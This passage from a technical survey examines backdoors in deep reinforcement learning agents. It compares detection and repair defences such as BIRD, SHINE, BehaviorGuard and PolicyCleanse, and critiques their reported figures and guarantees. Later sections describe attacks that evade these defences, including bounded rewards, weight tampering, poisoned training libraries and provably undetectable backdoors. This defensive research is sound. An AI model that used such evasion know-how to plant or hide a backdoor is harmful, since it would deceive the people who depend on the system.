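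Looking further ahead would take more computation, and Chen and colleagues found little benefit beyond four steps with humanoids. This is surprising because triggered MuJoCo agents typically need at least ten harmful steps to fail, but the rewards presumably start to drop well before then. In a task that gives a reward only at the end, a four-step trial would return zero for every candidate, so the planner would need a longer horizon or some other measure of progress.

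### Requirements and the price of a false alarm

| Defence | What the defender needs | What it changes | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe subspace | clean observations | every observation | no alarm needed, but may lose useful detail at every step |
| RTS | clean runs and the policy network | suspicious observations | a slightly wrong observation, which may lead to more |
| BehaviorGuard | clean runs and action probabilities | about half the actions after an alarm | actions unrelated to the present state |
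| Plan2Cleanse | a resettable simulator and triggers found in advance | actions near a known trigger | mainly lost time, if the simulator is accurate |

The safe subspace and RTS can only correct false observations. If the trigger is an opponent standing still, the observation is accurate, and restoring the true state would leave the trigger in place. BehaviorGuard and Plan2Cleanse can still help in that case because they change the agent's actions.

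Plan2Cleanse can tolerate the most false alarms, since a needless search usually ends in a reasonable move. But it needs the most preparation, and it doesn't react to a trigger that its earlier search missed. BehaviorGuard needs no advance search, and its false alarms didn't visibly harm clean play in Yu and colleagues' tests, but those tests used games that restart from much the same position. On a real road, a false alarm would make a car take half its steering commands from the same moment of an earlier drive.

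## Can a trojan be removed from the agent's network?

A run-time defence leaves the trojan in the network, so the defence has to keep working for as long as anyone uses the agent. The easiest way to try to remove the trojan is to train the agent a little longer in a clean environment, but the trigger never appears there, so the training doesn't penalise the agent for responding to it.

### More training without the trigger

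Suppose one neuron in a Breakout agent detects the attacker's patch. Let p be 1 when the patch is on the screen and 0 otherwise. The neuron's output is h = max(0, p − 0.5), and it feeds into the network's score for "left" through a weight w of 20. With the patch present, h is 0.5 and "left" gains 10 points, enough to outweigh everything else on the screen. Training adjusts a weight according to how much a small change in it would alter the output, which here is

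$$\frac{\partial z_{\text{left}}}{\partial w} = h$$

h is always 0 in clean play, so w stays at 20. The weights leading into the neuron don't change either, because a small change wouldn't switch the neuron on. Training on clean games, however many, would leave this trojan intact unless the training method also shrinks unused weights.

In real networks, neurons that respond to a trigger often serve other functions too, so clean training may disturb the trojan by accident. In the BIRD paper, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned trojaned agents in a clean environment, and this disturbed the trojan only slightly. With the trigger present, the score rose from 8.0 to 10.6 in Breakout and from 146 to 159 in Seaquest. Among the team and two-player games, the COMA team had the largest gain, from 1.3% to 5.3% of games won.

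Guo and colleagues found that a fine-tuning method from BackdooRL's developers significantly raised trojaned agents' winning rates in You Shall Not Pass and the ant race, where Chen and colleagues saw almost no change. Each team trained its own trojaned agents, and the two may have fine-tuned them for different lengths of time. According to Guo and colleagues, BackdooRL's developers found that fine-tuning didn't remove all the trojan behaviour.

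### Two Breakout results that seem to conflict

Yu and colleagues report that "direct retraining" raised the triggered Breakout score from 33.1 to 309.0, which seems to contradict the rise from 8.0 to 10.6. They don't state whether the trigger was present during retraining. In *SHINE*, Yuan and colleagues use a baseline with the same name. They retrained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in the operating environment, where the attacker's trigger kept appearing. An agent that responds to the trigger there gets the true, low reward and can learn to stop. In the example above, h would be 0.5 on triggered screens and training would change w.

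Yu and colleagues' figures suggest that they relied on the same procedure. For the QMIX team, both papers give a winning rate of 82.6% after direct retraining. The Breakout scores look different because the scales differ, but the share of the lost score that the agent regained is the same. In Yuan and colleagues' test the clean score was 22.33, and retraining raised the triggered score from 16.40 to 20.37:

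$$\frac{20.37 - 16.40}{22.33 - 16.40} = 66.9\%$$

Yu and colleagues' scores also give 66.9%, and three other defences match just as closely.

| Defence in Breakout | Share regained, earlier paper | Share regained, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Direct retraining | 66.9% (Yuan and colleagues) | 66.9% |
| STRIP | 99.8% (Yuan and colleagues) | 99.8% |
| BIRD | 90.0% (Chen and colleagues) | 90.0% |
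| Safe subspace | 45.5% (Chen and colleagues) | 45.5% |

These scores are most likely published figures converted to another scale, because separate tests on different agents would be unlikely to agree to three digits. However, Yu and colleagues write that they implemented direct retraining themselves, and they don't mention converting anyone's results. If the scores were converted, the trigger was present during direct retraining, and the two results don't conflict. The attacks also differed, since Chen and colleagues' was untargeted and the others were targeted. A single fixed response may be easier to unlearn than random actions, but neither comparison isolates that effect.

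Yu and colleagues' Breakout scores for SHINE, with and without the trigger, are each 19.94 times the corresponding scores that Yuan and colleagues published. Yu and colleagues' scores may therefore not be independent evidence that SHINE works outside the group that built it.

Direct retraining does not reliably repair the agent, even with the trigger present. In Yuan and colleagues' Pong test, it raised the score in the operating environment only from −0.01 to 0.03 and lowered the clean score from 0.68 to 0.29.

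### Resetting neurons before retraining

A defender with a clean environment has to supply the trigger, and usually has only a restored one. Chen and colleagues first tried adding the trigger restored by BIRD to the observations and retraining with the true rewards. The agents handled the restored trigger better but still failed on the attacker's. Random variations of the restored trigger helped only when that trigger was already very close to the attacker's. This failure is unsurprising, because a network can learn to recognise the restored trigger and cancel its effect while still responding to the attacker's.

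To reach the part of the trojan that retraining misses, BIRD relies on the overlap between the neurons that the two triggers activate:

1. The defender adds the restored trigger to the observations and records how active each neuron is.
2. The defender picks the 10 to 30 most active neurons and sets their weights to zero.
3. The whole network then trains with true rewards in an environment where the restored trigger appears periodically.

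The retraining solves

$$\max_\phi\ \eta(\pi_\phi, \Delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\phi(s)\,\Vert\,\pi'(s)\big) \le \epsilon_1$$

Here η(π_φ, Δ) is the retrained policy's return with the restored trigger Δ, and π′ is the trojaned policy as the defender received it. The KL divergence measures how far one set of action probabilities is from another. If the trojaned policy chooses "left" with probability 0.7 and "right" with 0.3, a retrained policy with 0.6 and 0.4 has a divergence of 0.02 from it, and one with 0.3 and 0.7 has a divergence of 0.34. The limit applies in clean states, where the trojaned policy plays well and is worth copying.

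Chen and colleagues tested the repaired agents with the attacker's own trigger in every observation, which a real defender couldn't do. The table compares the repairs in three games.

| Performance with the attacker's trigger | Qbert, score | COMA team, wins | You Shall Not Pass, wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 150 | 1.3% | 16.5% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 173 | 5.3% | 18.4% |
| BIRD without the reset | 0 | 6.7% | 29.5% |
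| BIRD with the reset | 12,694 | 90.7% | 46.7% |
| Clean play before repair, for comparison | 13,488 | 93.0% | 52.8% |

The COMA result is the clearest evidence that success against a restored trigger doesn't show that the attacker's trigger has stopped working. BIRD detected all five trojaned COMA policies, so the restored triggers did make them fail. Yet retraining on those triggers without the reset left the attacker's trigger almost as harmful as before. The Qbert comparison is less reliable because Chen and colleagues report the result without the reset as 0.0%, although Qbert is scored in points.

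With the reset, BIRD raised triggered performance close to the original clean level in all nine scenarios. In Breakout, for example, the triggered score rose from 8 to 269, compared with 298 in clean play. The drop in clean performance was usually small but not always negligible. The Space Invaders score fell from 610 to 529, and the ants' winning rate fell from 49.7% to 44.2%.

It is less certain that BIRD resets the right neurons. Neurons that are very active under the trigger may be very active all the time, and the experiments compare resetting them only with resetting none. A useful control would reset the same number of random neurons, or the ones most active in clean play. The results in You Shall Not Pass give some reason for doubt, because BIRD's verdicts there were no better than flagging every policy, but its repair still worked well. A poor restored trigger may be good enough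 to locate the trojan's neurons, or resetting any group of important neurons may disrupt the trojan.

Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who penalises large weights during training, so that no neuron becomes active enough to be singled out for the reset. BIRD raised these agents' Space Invaders score with the trigger present from 170 to 512, while their score without it fell from 582 to 563. The weight penalty itself weakened the attack, since an ordinary trojan cut the triggered score to 19. The penalty also limits all weights equally. An attacker who penalised only unusual activity in response to the trigger might hide the trojan better and weaken the attack less.

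### Teaching better responses by imitation

When an opponent's movements are the trigger, Guo and colleagues use the sequences that PolicyCleanse found to record episodes in which the agent fails. They then correct the recordings. For each recorded action, the defender puts the simulator back into the same state and looks for the action that leads to the highest return:

$$\hat a_n = \arg\max_{a_n} \sum_{t=n}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,t-n} r_t$$

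Suppose a humanoid locks its knee at step 30 of a triggered episode and falls, earning a return of −9 from that step onward. If bending the knee in the same state would have kept it upright and earned 6, the defender replaces "lock" with "bend" in the recording. Guo and colleagues search for the better actions with policy gradients. A defender with a trusted agent could instead use the action that agent would take in each state.

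Finally, the defender trains the suspect network to imitate a mixture of corrected episodes and its own normal games. The corrected episodes teach it to act sensibly after the trigger, and the normal games preserve its ordinary skill. Unlike the trigger search, this step requires access to the network's weights.

Imitation is weak here because the corrected actions cover only states from failed episodes, and in many of those states the humanoid is already falling. A repaired agent that responds well to the trigger soon reaches upright states that those episodes don't contain. The normal games include similar positions, but in them the recurrent network has no memory of a trigger. The repair therefore depends on the network combining what it learns from the failed episodes with what it learns from the normal games.

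Guo and colleagues tested the repaired agents against an opponent that performed the attacker's own trigger. Their method beat the earlier fine-tuning method's winning rate by at least 3% in every game, using the same number of training examples. Both methods greatly improved the agents in You Shall Not Pass and the ant race, so the restored triggers may not account for all of the improvement.

PolicyCleanse also trains on many restored triggers, whereas BIRD uses one. In a test on one randomly chosen agent, about 1,500 triggers gave the best results for humanoids, while results for ants got worse above 1,000. A varied set is more likely to include sequences close to the attacker's, which may be why this method works without a reset. But the set can't cover a trigger unlike anything the search found. Repair took close to two hours per agent.

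### Retraining while the attacker is active

SHINE retrains the agent in its operating environment, where the agent encounters the attacker's actual trigger. Here, Yuan and colleagues use the restored trigger for a different purpose, to sort observations. They treat an observation as triggered if the relevant part of it is close to the restored trigger, and as clean otherwise.

Let π be the original policy, π̂ the retrained one, and η̂ the return in the operating environment. SHINE maximises an estimate of the new policy's return based on games played by the old one:

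$$L_\pi(\hat\pi) = \hat\eta(\pi) + \sum_{\hat s} \hat\rho^{\pi}(\hat s) \sum_a \hat\pi(a \mid \hat s)\, A_\pi(\hat s, a)$$

The advantage A is how much better an action is than the old policy's average choice in the same state, and ρ̂ weights each state by how often the old policy visits it. SHINE adds two constraints:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{all states}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\hat\pi)\big] \le \epsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{clean states}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\hat\pi)\big] \le \epsilon$$

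The first keeps the estimate L accurate, which it is only for policies close to the old one. The second preserves clean play.

With ε at 0.01, the first constraint can't apply to the retraining as a whole. Suppose a Breakout agent chooses "left" with probability 0.97 when triggered, and the repaired agent chooses evenly among the four actions. The divergence in those states is about 1.2. If one state in ten is triggered, the average over all states is at least 0.12, twelve times the limit. The constraint presumably applies to each round of training, so many small steps can add up to a large change.

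The sorting explains why an inaccurate restored trigger is so harmful. If SHINE mistakes a triggered observation for a clean one, the second constraint preserves the agent's trojaned response. When Yuan and colleagues retrained the Pong agent, it scored 0.12 in the operating environment with FeatureRE's trigger and 0.73 with SHINE's. Retraining with Neural Cleanse's trigger lowered the Breakout agent's score from 16.4 to 11.5.

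### What SHINE guarantees

Yuan and colleagues claim two guarantees. The first relies on a standard result in reinforcement learning:

$$\hat\eta(\hat\pi) \ge L_\pi(\hat\pi) - C \max_{\hat s} \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\hat\pi)$$

If π̂ equals π, the right-hand side is exactly the old return. Any policy that raises the right-hand side therefore has a higher return in the operating environment than the old one. The second guarantee is a theorem about returns in the clean environment:

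$$|\eta(\pi) - \eta(\hat\pi)| \le C \max_s \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\hat\pi)$$

The theorem can't hold as stated. A game with one state and two actions, worth 1 point and 0 points, is a counterexample. The old policy chooses each action half the time. If the new policy chooses the better action with probability 0.51, the return changes by 0.01 and the divergence is 0.0002, so C has to be at least 50. If the probability is 0.501, the return changes by 0.001 and the divergence is 0.000002, so C has to be at least 500. As the change shrinks, the required C grows without limit. Chen and colleagues' inequality for BIRD has the same form and the same problem.

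A weaker version does hold, with a square root:

$$|\eta(\pi) - \eta(\hat\pi)| \le \frac{\max|A_\pi|}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{2 \max_s \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\hat\pi)}$$

At γ = 0.99 and a divergence of at most 0.01, the clean return can change by up to 14 times the largest advantage. Constraining the divergence is still a sound way to protect clean play, but the guarantee is weaker than Yuan and colleagues' theorem implies. Both guarantees also depend on the largest divergence in any state, whereas SHINE limits only the average over sampled states and has to estimate the advantages.

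Even if both guarantees held exactly, they wouldn't show that the trojan is gone, so the evidence that SHINE removes trojans has to come from its tests. A "repair" that left the network unchanged would satisfy both guarantees, because its return would be no worse than before and its divergence would be zero. A higher return in the operating environment could also come from the agent playing better when the trigger is absent, while its response to the trigger stays the same.

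### How well SHINE's repair works

The next table gives average performance before and after retraining. In the operating environment, the attacker's own trigger appeared at random steps.

| Game | Operating: original | Operating: direct retraining | Operating: SHINE | Clean: original → SHINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, score | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| Breakout, score | 16.4 | 20.4 | 28.6 | 22.3 → 25.4 |
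| Space Invaders, score | 108 | 639 | 833 | 685 → 835 |
| QMIX team, wins | 19.6% | 82.6% | 99.1% | 99.6% → 99.2% |
| COMA team, wins | 62.0% | 88.9% | 92.3% | 96.3% → 97.0% |
| You Shall Not Pass, wins | 17.9% | 27.8% | 48.2% | 49.8% → 49.5% |
| Sumo (humanoids), wins | 10.4% | 23.6% | 32.4% | 29.3% → 33.5% |
| Run to Goal (ants), wins | 16.2% | 37.6% | 52.4% | 52.0% → 52.9% |

Yuan and colleagues report nearly full recovery or better in every game, with no real loss in clean play. Part of the gain in Breakout probably comes from extra training, because SHINE also raised a clean Breakout agent's score in the operating environment from 19.5 to 25.0. SHINE's advantage over direct retraining was smaller against an untargeted attack in Pong, where SHINE reached 0.53 in the operating environment and direct retraining reached 0.41.

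The constraint on clean play needs careful tuning. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 in Pong barely changed the score in the operating environment but lowered the clean score from 0.73 to 0.33. The constraint also needs clean states, so when the trigger was in every observation, Yuan and colleagues had to create artificial ones by masking the restored trigger. The Breakout agent then scored 30.3 in the operating environment but only 20.4 in clean play.

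Because the agent trains on the attacker's actual trigger, good results in the operating environment are direct evidence that the trigger no longer works. But this depends on the attacker continuing to show the trigger during retraining. If the attacker stops, the operating environment is effectively clean, and the agent gets no chance to correct its response to the trigger.

### Pruning and the TrojAI repair results

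Pruning permanently removes neurons, usually by fixing their output at zero. One version removes neurons that are strongly active under a restored trigger. Another removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs, because they contribute little to the main task and may be used by the trojan. Fine-pruning adds training on clean inputs afterwards to recover any lost skill. In the Breakout example, removing the patch-detecting neuron would delete the trojan without affecting normal play. If a trojan shares neurons with useful behaviour, pruning those neurons damages both.

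There is little direct evidence on pruning a policy's network. Chen and colleagues list pruning as future work, though the reset in BIRD is close to it. Many networks use neurons like the one in the example, which output zero for any negative input. If the reset sets all the incoming weights and the bias of such a neuron to zero, the neuron outputs zero and standard training software gives it no gradient, so it never recovers. In that case, BIRD prunes the network before retraining it. Chen and colleagues don't measure the reset without retraining, so their results don't show what pruning alone would achieve.

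The repair results from TrojAI that Reese and colleagues describe come from image classifiers and language models, not agents. NIST scored each repair by its fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{ASR_{\text{before}} - ASR_{\text{after}}}{ASR_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

ASR, the attack success rate, is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's result. For a clean model, the first factor counts as 1. A repair that cuts the ASR by 90% but loses a fifth of the accuracy scores 0.72.

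Simple weight pruning scored 0.52 on image classifiers. The attack still worked on 24% of triggered images, and accuracy on clean images fell to 71% for trojaned models and 51% for clean models. Pruning every suspect model as a precaution would therefore badly damage many clean ones. SRI's best method scored 0.97, but it corrects the network's internal activity as each input arrives and needed 288 labelled models for training.

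Another TrojAI method, Selective Amnesia, works without knowledge of the trigger. The defender first trains the classifier on clean images with random labels, so that it forgets both its main task and the trojan, and then reteaches the main task with a small set of correct labels. Reese and colleagues report good results for images and text. For an agent, the correct labels could be the actions that the suspect policy chose in clean play. But a few slightly wrong moves can lose a game, so relearning may take far more data for a policy than for a classifier. Across the programme, Reese and colleagues consider complete removal of a trojan an unsolved problem.

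### How can a defender check a repair?

The strongest results above come from tests with the attacker's own trigger, which a defender who found the trojan in a clean environment doesn't have. Such a defender can run the trigger search again on the repaired agent. Suppose that half of all repairs fail, and that a new search finds the remaining trojan in 70% of those cases and never raises a false alarm. The chance that an agent which passes is still trojaned is

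$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5} \approx 23\%$$

If the defender tests the repair with the same search that guided it, the true figure is probably higher than the measured one, because retraining has already removed the agent's response to the triggers this search finds most easily. A different search method would be a better test. Some trojans can return after further training, so even a sound check covers only the network as it is now.

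A defender who has recordings of a real attack can better test whether a repair worked, because the recorded observations contain the attacker's trigger even if the defender doesn't know where it is. The defender can feed these observations to the repaired network and check whether it still chooses the harmful actions. If the network has memory, the defender has to replay each episode from the beginning so that the network receives the whole trigger.

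## What happens when the defences' assumptions do not hold?

Each defence assumes something about the trigger or how the attacker planted it, and an attacker who knows the defence can choose a trojan that breaks the assumption. A repaired agent that passes every check may therefore still contain a kind of trojan the defender did not consider. Researchers have measured how much less effective a defence becomes when some of these assumptions fail, but there are only arguments about the others.

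### The trigger lies outside normal observations

The safe-subspace projection depends most on the trigger looking unlike clean play, because it deletes only what hardly varies there. To test this dependence, Vyas and colleagues trained a Breakout agent with TrojDRL's strong targeted attack but replaced the patch with a missing tile in the wall. This trigger looks ordinary because tiles go missing in every game. However, they write that the game's mechanics prevent this particular gap from appearing by accident, presumably because the ball can't reach a tile surrounded by intact ones.

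The projection lifted the agent's score above its clean level when the trigger was an ordinary patch, but it didn't raise the score when the trigger was the missing tile, no matter how many clean observations the defender collected. Changing how many directions the projection kept also made little difference. Vyas and colleagues saw a slight improvement above 25,000 directions, but better removal of the trigger can't explain it, because an observation has only 28,224 numbers and a projection that keeps nearly all the directions deletes almost nothing.

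A rough calculation shows why the method fails here. Suppose a tile's pixels change by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the tile breaks, and the tile is missing in 1% of clean frames. Each of those pixels has a variance of

$$0.5^2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 \approx 0.0025$$

In Breakout, Bharti and colleagues discarded only directions with a variance below 10⁻¹⁰, so the projection keeps the tile. It also keeps combinations of missing tiles that never occur in play, because a subspace that contains the change made by each missing tile also contains every sum of those changes.

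Vyas and colleagues' own detector, which monitors neurons, caught an in-distribution trigger, the cross of lava, but in a different game. The two results therefore don't show that the detector succeeds where the projection fails.

### Planting the trojan distorts the rewards

BIRD searches for patterns that the value function overrates, so it needs false rewards large enough to make the trigger stand out. Suppose a good Breakout position has an estimated return of 5. If false rewards raise the estimate for a screen with the trigger to 23, few other patterns can score as high. If the attacker keeps the altered rewards within narrow bounds and the estimate reaches only 5.5, the value network's ordinary errors may give many other patterns equally high scores.

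In 2025, Ethan Rathbun, Alina Oprea and Christopher Amato published an attack with bounded reward changes. Yu and colleagues tested three defences against it and against two attacks with sequential triggers. The table gives mitigation rates, where 1 means full recovery.

| Attack | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks, all games | 0.883 | 1.074 | 1.054 |
| Bounded reward changes | 0.641 | 0.722 | 1.090 |
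| Sequential trigger, Atari | 0.737 | 0.875 | 0.981 |
| Sequential trigger, cooperative teams | 0.817 | 0.840 | 0.953 |

Under bounded reward changes, BIRD lost about a quarter of its effectiveness and SHINE about a third, while BehaviorGuard lost none. These figures come from the BehaviorGuard paper, which does not put its own method through an equivalent test and leaves attackers who minimise drift in the action probabilities to future work.

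Part of the fall may not be due to the attack. Several of Yu and colleagues' scores for BIRD and SHINE under ordinary attacks appear to be published figures expressed on another scale, and those scores average to exactly the 0.883 and 1.074 in the first row. The scores under the newer attacks presumably come from their own runs. If their versions of BIRD and SHINE repair agents less well than the originals, the newer attacks do less damage than the table suggests. BehaviorGuard's 1.090 also matches, to three decimals, its average over the four Atari games under ordinary attacks. Scores for individual games would help to show whether this is a coincidence.

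Yu and colleagues attribute this to the newer attacks, which make the trigger harder to identify by suppressing reward anomalies or spreading the trigger over time. For attacks that bound the false rewards used in training, this explanation fits BIRD better than SHINE. In single-player games, SHINE uses the real results of recorded episodes, and bounding the false rewards during training doesn't reduce the real losses afterwards. The triggered agents must have lost real reward, because otherwise there would have been none to recover.

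*Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a newer attack that restricts the distortion further, using false rewards that keep the value function nearly consistent and bound the change in return. It reports attack success near 100% across 12 Atari games, but this figure does not measure how well defences work against the attack.

An attacker can also avoid false rewards by changing the weights of a trained network. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) did this to agents for six Atari games without using any training data. In clean play, the altered agents kept 85% to 100% of a normal agent's performance. Their value functions were never trained on triggered screens, so there is no particular reason to expect them to overrate those screens. The next table compares these agents' average scores after each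 defence with those of ordinary TrojDRL agents.

| Game | SHINE, TrojDRL | SHINE, altered weights | BIRD, TrojDRL | BIRD, altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | −20.4 | 20.0 | −19.9 |
| Breakout | 330 | 5.0 | 275 | 16.9 |
| Space Invaders | 545 | 190 | 548 | 264 |

Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so the agents with altered weights lost nearly every point. These scores are stronger evidence than the mitigation rates because the same versions of BIRD and SHINE repaired the TrojDRL agents in all three games.

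Vyas and colleagues' claim that the attack bypasses both defences entirely is slightly too strong for Space Invaders. They report that a normal agent scores about 600 and that the trigger cut the undefended score by 73%, which implies a triggered score of roughly 160. The average with BIRD was 264, a modest improvement, with individual results from 115 to 620. SHINE's failure is harder to explain because SHINE doesn't use the value function in these games. Scores measured after the whole defence has run can't show whether the trigger search or the retraining went wrong.

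### The value function comes from the trojaned training

A trained agent can act without its value function, so an attacker can train a second, clean value function and supply it with the trojaned policy. Chen and colleagues discuss how to extend BIRD to this case and to cases where the supplier provides no value function, but their main results all use the value function from the trojaned training.

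Suppose the trigger makes a Breakout agent move left and miss the ball. A trojaned value function might predict a return of 21 for that move and 5 for the correct one, so the trigger raises the predicted return and BIRD's search moves towards it. If the value function is accurate, it might predict only 3 for the harmful move. The trigger then lowers the predicted return, and the search moves away from it. The defender finds no pattern that ruins the real return, so the agent passes the check.

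Training a new value function wouldn't help. If the defender fitted one by running the suspect policy in a clean environment, it would learn from true rewards on trigger-free screens and lack the error that BIRD exploits. Comparing the supplied function's predictions with real returns in clean play wouldn't expose the swap either, since both versions should be accurate there. The defender could reverse the search and look for patterns that lower a value estimate learned from true rewards. Those patterns would include the trigger, but also adversarial examples, which clean policies have too.

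### The trigger is a single fixed pattern

SHINE and Neural Cleanse both look for one pattern that fits every observation. BIRD's patch can change from state to state, but it also handles one observation at a time. The sequential triggers in the table of mitigation rates are spread over several steps, which breaks the assumption that a single observation contains the whole trigger.

SHINE's effect falls by more than that table suggests, because the table's first row averages over every kind of game. Under ordinary attacks on Atari games alone, Yu and colleagues' scores give mitigation rates of 0.92 for BIRD and 1.25 for SHINE. Compared with those rates, SHINE loses 30% of its effect against the patch that moves around the corners of the screen, rather than the 19% implied by the table, and BIRD loses 20%. For the cooperative teams, the ordinary averages are 0.96 and 0.94, and the losses are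 15% and 10%.

BIRD and SHINE both report failed attempts to train an effective trojan with a moving patch, which made the assumption of a fixed trigger look fairly safe. BadRL (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes triggers that differ from one observation to the next, and its agents took the attacker's action on every triggered step in four Atari games. However, its printed algorithm adds one tuned pattern to every screen it selects, so it is unclear whether BadRL breaks the assumption.

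Cui and colleagues also report, without giving scores, that Neural Cleanse couldn't locate the trigger and that the safe-subspace projection couldn't stop it from working. The Neural Cleanse result adds little, since the method also does badly against ordinary patches on Breakout agents. The projection's failure is more informative because the projection does remove ordinary patches. Cui and colleagues attribute this failure to how little their trigger changes the observation.

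PolicyCleanse makes a looser assumption, that sequences similar to the attacker's also activate the trojan. In their appendix, Guo and colleagues concede that the method is sensitive to attackers who adapt to it, but argue that adapting would make the trojan less effective and less stealthy. The argument is plausible for a physical robot, because an attacker can't repeat a movement exactly, so an agent that requires an exact match would often miss the real trigger. It is less convincing for software agents, because their opponents can repeat a sequence exactly.

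### Triggers appear often enough to study

SHINE and BehaviorGuard both have more evidence to use when the trigger appears often, but BadRL shows it only when a wrong action would be especially harmful. The table gives Cui and colleagues' figures.

| Game | Steps with trigger, TrojDRL | Steps with trigger, BadRL | Performance lost under BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 12.47% | 4.69% | 100% |
| Breakout | 1.04% | 0.47% | 84.9% |
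| Qbert | 2.02% | 0.99% | 75.9% |
| Space Invaders | 8.62% | 4.90% | 76.1% |

It is less certain that BadRL does more damage than TrojDRL. Cui and colleagues report that TrojDRL reduced the agents' performance by 3.13%, 5.35% and 32.63% in Breakout, Qbert and Space Invaders, while *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* gives reductions of 53.13%, 75.35% and 72.63%. Both papers give the same clean performance for TrojDRL in these games, to two decimals, so one of them probably misprints the losses.

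In Breakout, BadRL's trigger appears on about one step in 213. If those steps are isolated, they can't produce the five consecutive flags that BehaviorGuard requires. If a detector flagged single steps instead, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct at the detection and false-alarm rates that Guo and Huang measured in Breakout against a different attack. Guo and Huang also found that triggered Atari agents need at least seven harmful steps in a row to fail, but this probably doesn't hold for an attacker who chooses when to attack.

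For SHINE, if triggered steps fell at random, a 200-step recording would contain none with probability

$$(1 - 0.0047)^{200} \approx 39\%$$

The figure would be lower for failed episodes, because the trigger causes many of them. Still, Yuan and colleagues tested SHINE only with a trigger that appeared in at least 10% of steps, about 20 times as often.

A rare trigger doesn't affect BIRD's search because the search takes place in a clean environment. But BadRL also tampers with only 0.002% to 0.003% of training steps and uses small false rewards, which may distort the value function less. Cui and colleagues tested BadRL only against Neural Cleanse and the projection, so we can only predict how BIRD, SHINE or BehaviorGuard would perform against it.

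### The retraining software is trustworthy

BIRD, SHINE and PolicyCleanse all repair an agent by retraining it, often with code from a public library. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* also describes an attack on such a library. The attacker alters the rollout buffer, which stores the recent observations, actions and rewards that the network learns from. Any agent that trains with the altered buffer acquires the trojan, including one the defender is trying to repair. Starting again from random weights or with a different network design wouldn't prevent this.

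Without a defence, this attack reduced the agents' performance by amounts ranging from 41% in Breakout to 100% in Pong. Vyas and colleagues claim that it defeats every defence that relies on retraining. The claim is reasonable if the defender retrains with the altered code, but they support it with argument rather than test results, since their scores for BIRD and SHINE are for the altered-weights attack.

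A defender could avoid the problem by retraining with software from a different source. Vyas and colleagues expect few users to do so, because small changes to reinforcement learning code can ruin the results, so people copy the original set-up closely. They also cite real incidents, including one in which a malicious package replaced a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. BehaviorGuard doesn't retrain the agent, so it avoids this risk. A defender could also rerun BIRD's trigger search after a repair, which might reveal a trojan planted during retraining.

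In a two-player game, the opponent is also part of the training set-up. *Fox in the Henhouse* describes how a downloaded opponent can plant a trojan just by playing against the learning agent. Corrupting 3% of the training data was enough to plant a trojan that activated more than 90% of the time and cut the victim's performance by 80%. A defender who retrains a suspect agent against a downloaded opponent could therefore remove one trojan but introduce another.

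### Can a trojan be impossible to detect?

A better detector might still find the trojans that defeat current defences. For classifiers, however, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build trojans that no practical detector could find.

Their attacker trains a classifier h̃ that answers 1 or −1, and keeps a secret key bk. With the key, the attacker can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ that gets the opposite answer:

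$$x' = \text{Activate}(x;\, bk), \qquad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$$

The trojan is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h̃ from an honestly trained classifier. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the classifier.

The first result covers a defender who can only feed inputs to the classifier and read its answers. It applies to any classifier and assumes secure digital signatures, which are codes that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trojan responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature, so finding even one input on which the trojaned and original classifiers differ would mean forging a signature. At a typical security level of 128 bits, a guess succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries, compared with about once in a million for random play to hit the ten secret moves in the earlier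 example.

A trojan built this way would also be hard to remove. A defender who has seen triggered inputs can't use them to trigger the trojan on a new input, so recordings like those SHINE needs wouldn't yield a reusable trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that the trojan can survive further training by gradient descent.

A defender who can read the network might notice the signature check. In the second result, the trojan stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data, but only in simple models where a layer of random features feeds the output. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. For random Fourier features, the proof assumes that no efficient algorithm solves a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. For networks with one hidden layer of random neurons, it assumes that no efficient algorithm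 solves sparse principal component analysis, the search for a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that "under standard cryptographic assumptions, detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", which is true of the trojans they construct. TrojAI's detectors find many ordinary trojans, but a clean result can't guarantee that an untrusted supplier's model has none.

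A defender may be able to remove a trojan without detecting it. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt the trigger if the defender knows the trigger's maximum size, but an attacker who knows about the noise can prepare a trigger that withstands it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that removal without detection is sometimes possible, depending on the properties of the correct answers rather than those of the model. Their methods need only the model's outputs and use random self-reducibility, which replaces one question with several random ones.

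In a simplified example, the correct output is always three times the input. A trojaned model outputs −100 for the trigger input 7 but is right for almost every other input. The defender picks a random number, say 20, and gives the model 27 and 20 instead of 7. The model outputs 81 and 60, and the difference is 21, the correct output for 7. The defender gets this result without giving the model the trigger or needing to know that 7 is one.

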